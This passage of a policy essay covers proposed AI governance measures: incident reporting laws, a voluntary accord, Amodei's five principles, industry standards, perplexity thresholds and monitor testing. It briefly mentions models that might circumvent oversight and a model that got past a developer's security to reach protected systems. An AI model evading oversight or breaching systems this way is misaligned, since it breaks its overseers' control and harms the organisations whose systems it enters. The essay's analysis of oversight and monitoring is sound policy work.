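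OpenAI's account of its own duties reflects this limited reach. The processes in its governance framework cover models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight. The governance framework's severe risks include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. That threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the Hugging Face break-in still fell far below it.

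In September, OpenAI's Lehane said companies should have to notify an organisation promptly in writing if their models get past its security during development or testing and reach its protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI's call for this duty suggests that it did not clearly exist already.

From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will add a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI has supported that law, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, and wants other states to converge on the safeguards these laws share until Congress adopts a national version.

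The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader in that six of the largest companies signed it on September 29. They pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

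A company can also meet a legal duty in form only. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will prepare one document for the law and another for its real decisions if it has to. OpenAI also has two documents. A company may do this in good faith because it wants its own policy to go beyond the legal minimum. But regulators can enforce only the document that the law requires, and the company can still change the policy that governs its hardest decisions.

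By December 2026, the US government still had no general power to stop a developer from training a dangerous model or giving it to staff. When it wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, it had to use export controls.

### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law to fill that gap. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and Mynavi News describe its five principles, several of which would apply well before release.

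| Principle | What a developer would have to do | Earliest stage it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents | Before training |
| Testing and audit | Submit to tests by the government or bodies it licenses, which could lead to a ban on use or release | Training |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent reviewers access like that of employees | Training |
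| Waiting period | Wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor | Internal use |
| Safety standards that rise with capability | Meet the standard for the model's level of ability, or stop | Training |

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps building better versions of itself without human involvement. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, which would allow 26, so it mainly gives researchers a little time to study each new model.

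During the 14 days, Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety. Even a company acting in good faith would find this hard to decide. When OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions for longer, the model became both safer and more useful. A mandatory rule would have to settle such cases in advance and stop developers from avoiding the wait by making many improvements, each too small to trigger it.

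Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed every rule. This liability would help with the incentive problem in the coding agent example, because the company would expect to pay for more of the damage.

thezvi supports most of this but doubts that it has enough force. He doesn't know how a legislator could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game, and he wants Anthropic to explain how an audit would lead to consequences. The reported principles do include a power to block a model. How much that is worth depends on the evidence a regulator would need before using it. If the regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer could benefit from weak testing. If the developer had to show that its model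 was safe enough, missing evidence would count against release.

Others think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Even his milder plan faces large political obstacles. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after the September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

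### Standards written by the industry

Developers could agree on common gates before any law requires them. Lehane said OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", starting with how they monitor their models. Voluntary standards would probably be quicker than legislation, and the people writing them would know how training works.

They would also set the test for their own products, and a developer that refused to join would face no penalty. Even willing companies may not be free to agree on everything. Amodei warned in September that some useful forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" and would need government help. The difficulty is probably competition law, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

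On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI made its own proposal. It would require developers to demonstrate safeguards at each capability threshold and would set evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI argues for common rules because it now makes costly safety decisions, such as the September pause, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

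OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. It also proposed an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems and require audits. The 2026 proposal has a more definite measure of capability but leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, as Infocom reports.

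The proposed measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. It shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to one in four would lower the perplexity to 4, which is better.

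OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, partly because models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. A model that divides the passage into 50 pieces has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, while one that divides it into 100 has a perplexity of e, or about 2.7. Developers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of pieces, but they would also need a shared text that none of the models had seen in training. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

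Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which is a more serious weakness. With more reinforcement learning, which OpenAI plans for its later GPT-6 models, a model could become much better at hacking while its base model's perplexity stayed the same. A threshold based mainly on perplexity would miss that change, so assessments of agents would have to rely mostly on the "other evaluations".

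The first threshold would test whether a developer can monitor its model, which is a sensible place to start because many other safeguards depend on monitoring. But OpenAI hasn't proposed how much misconduct a monitor must catch or who would test it. If each company planted its own examples of misconduct and graded its own monitor, the shared gate would have the same weakness as the companies' private gates.
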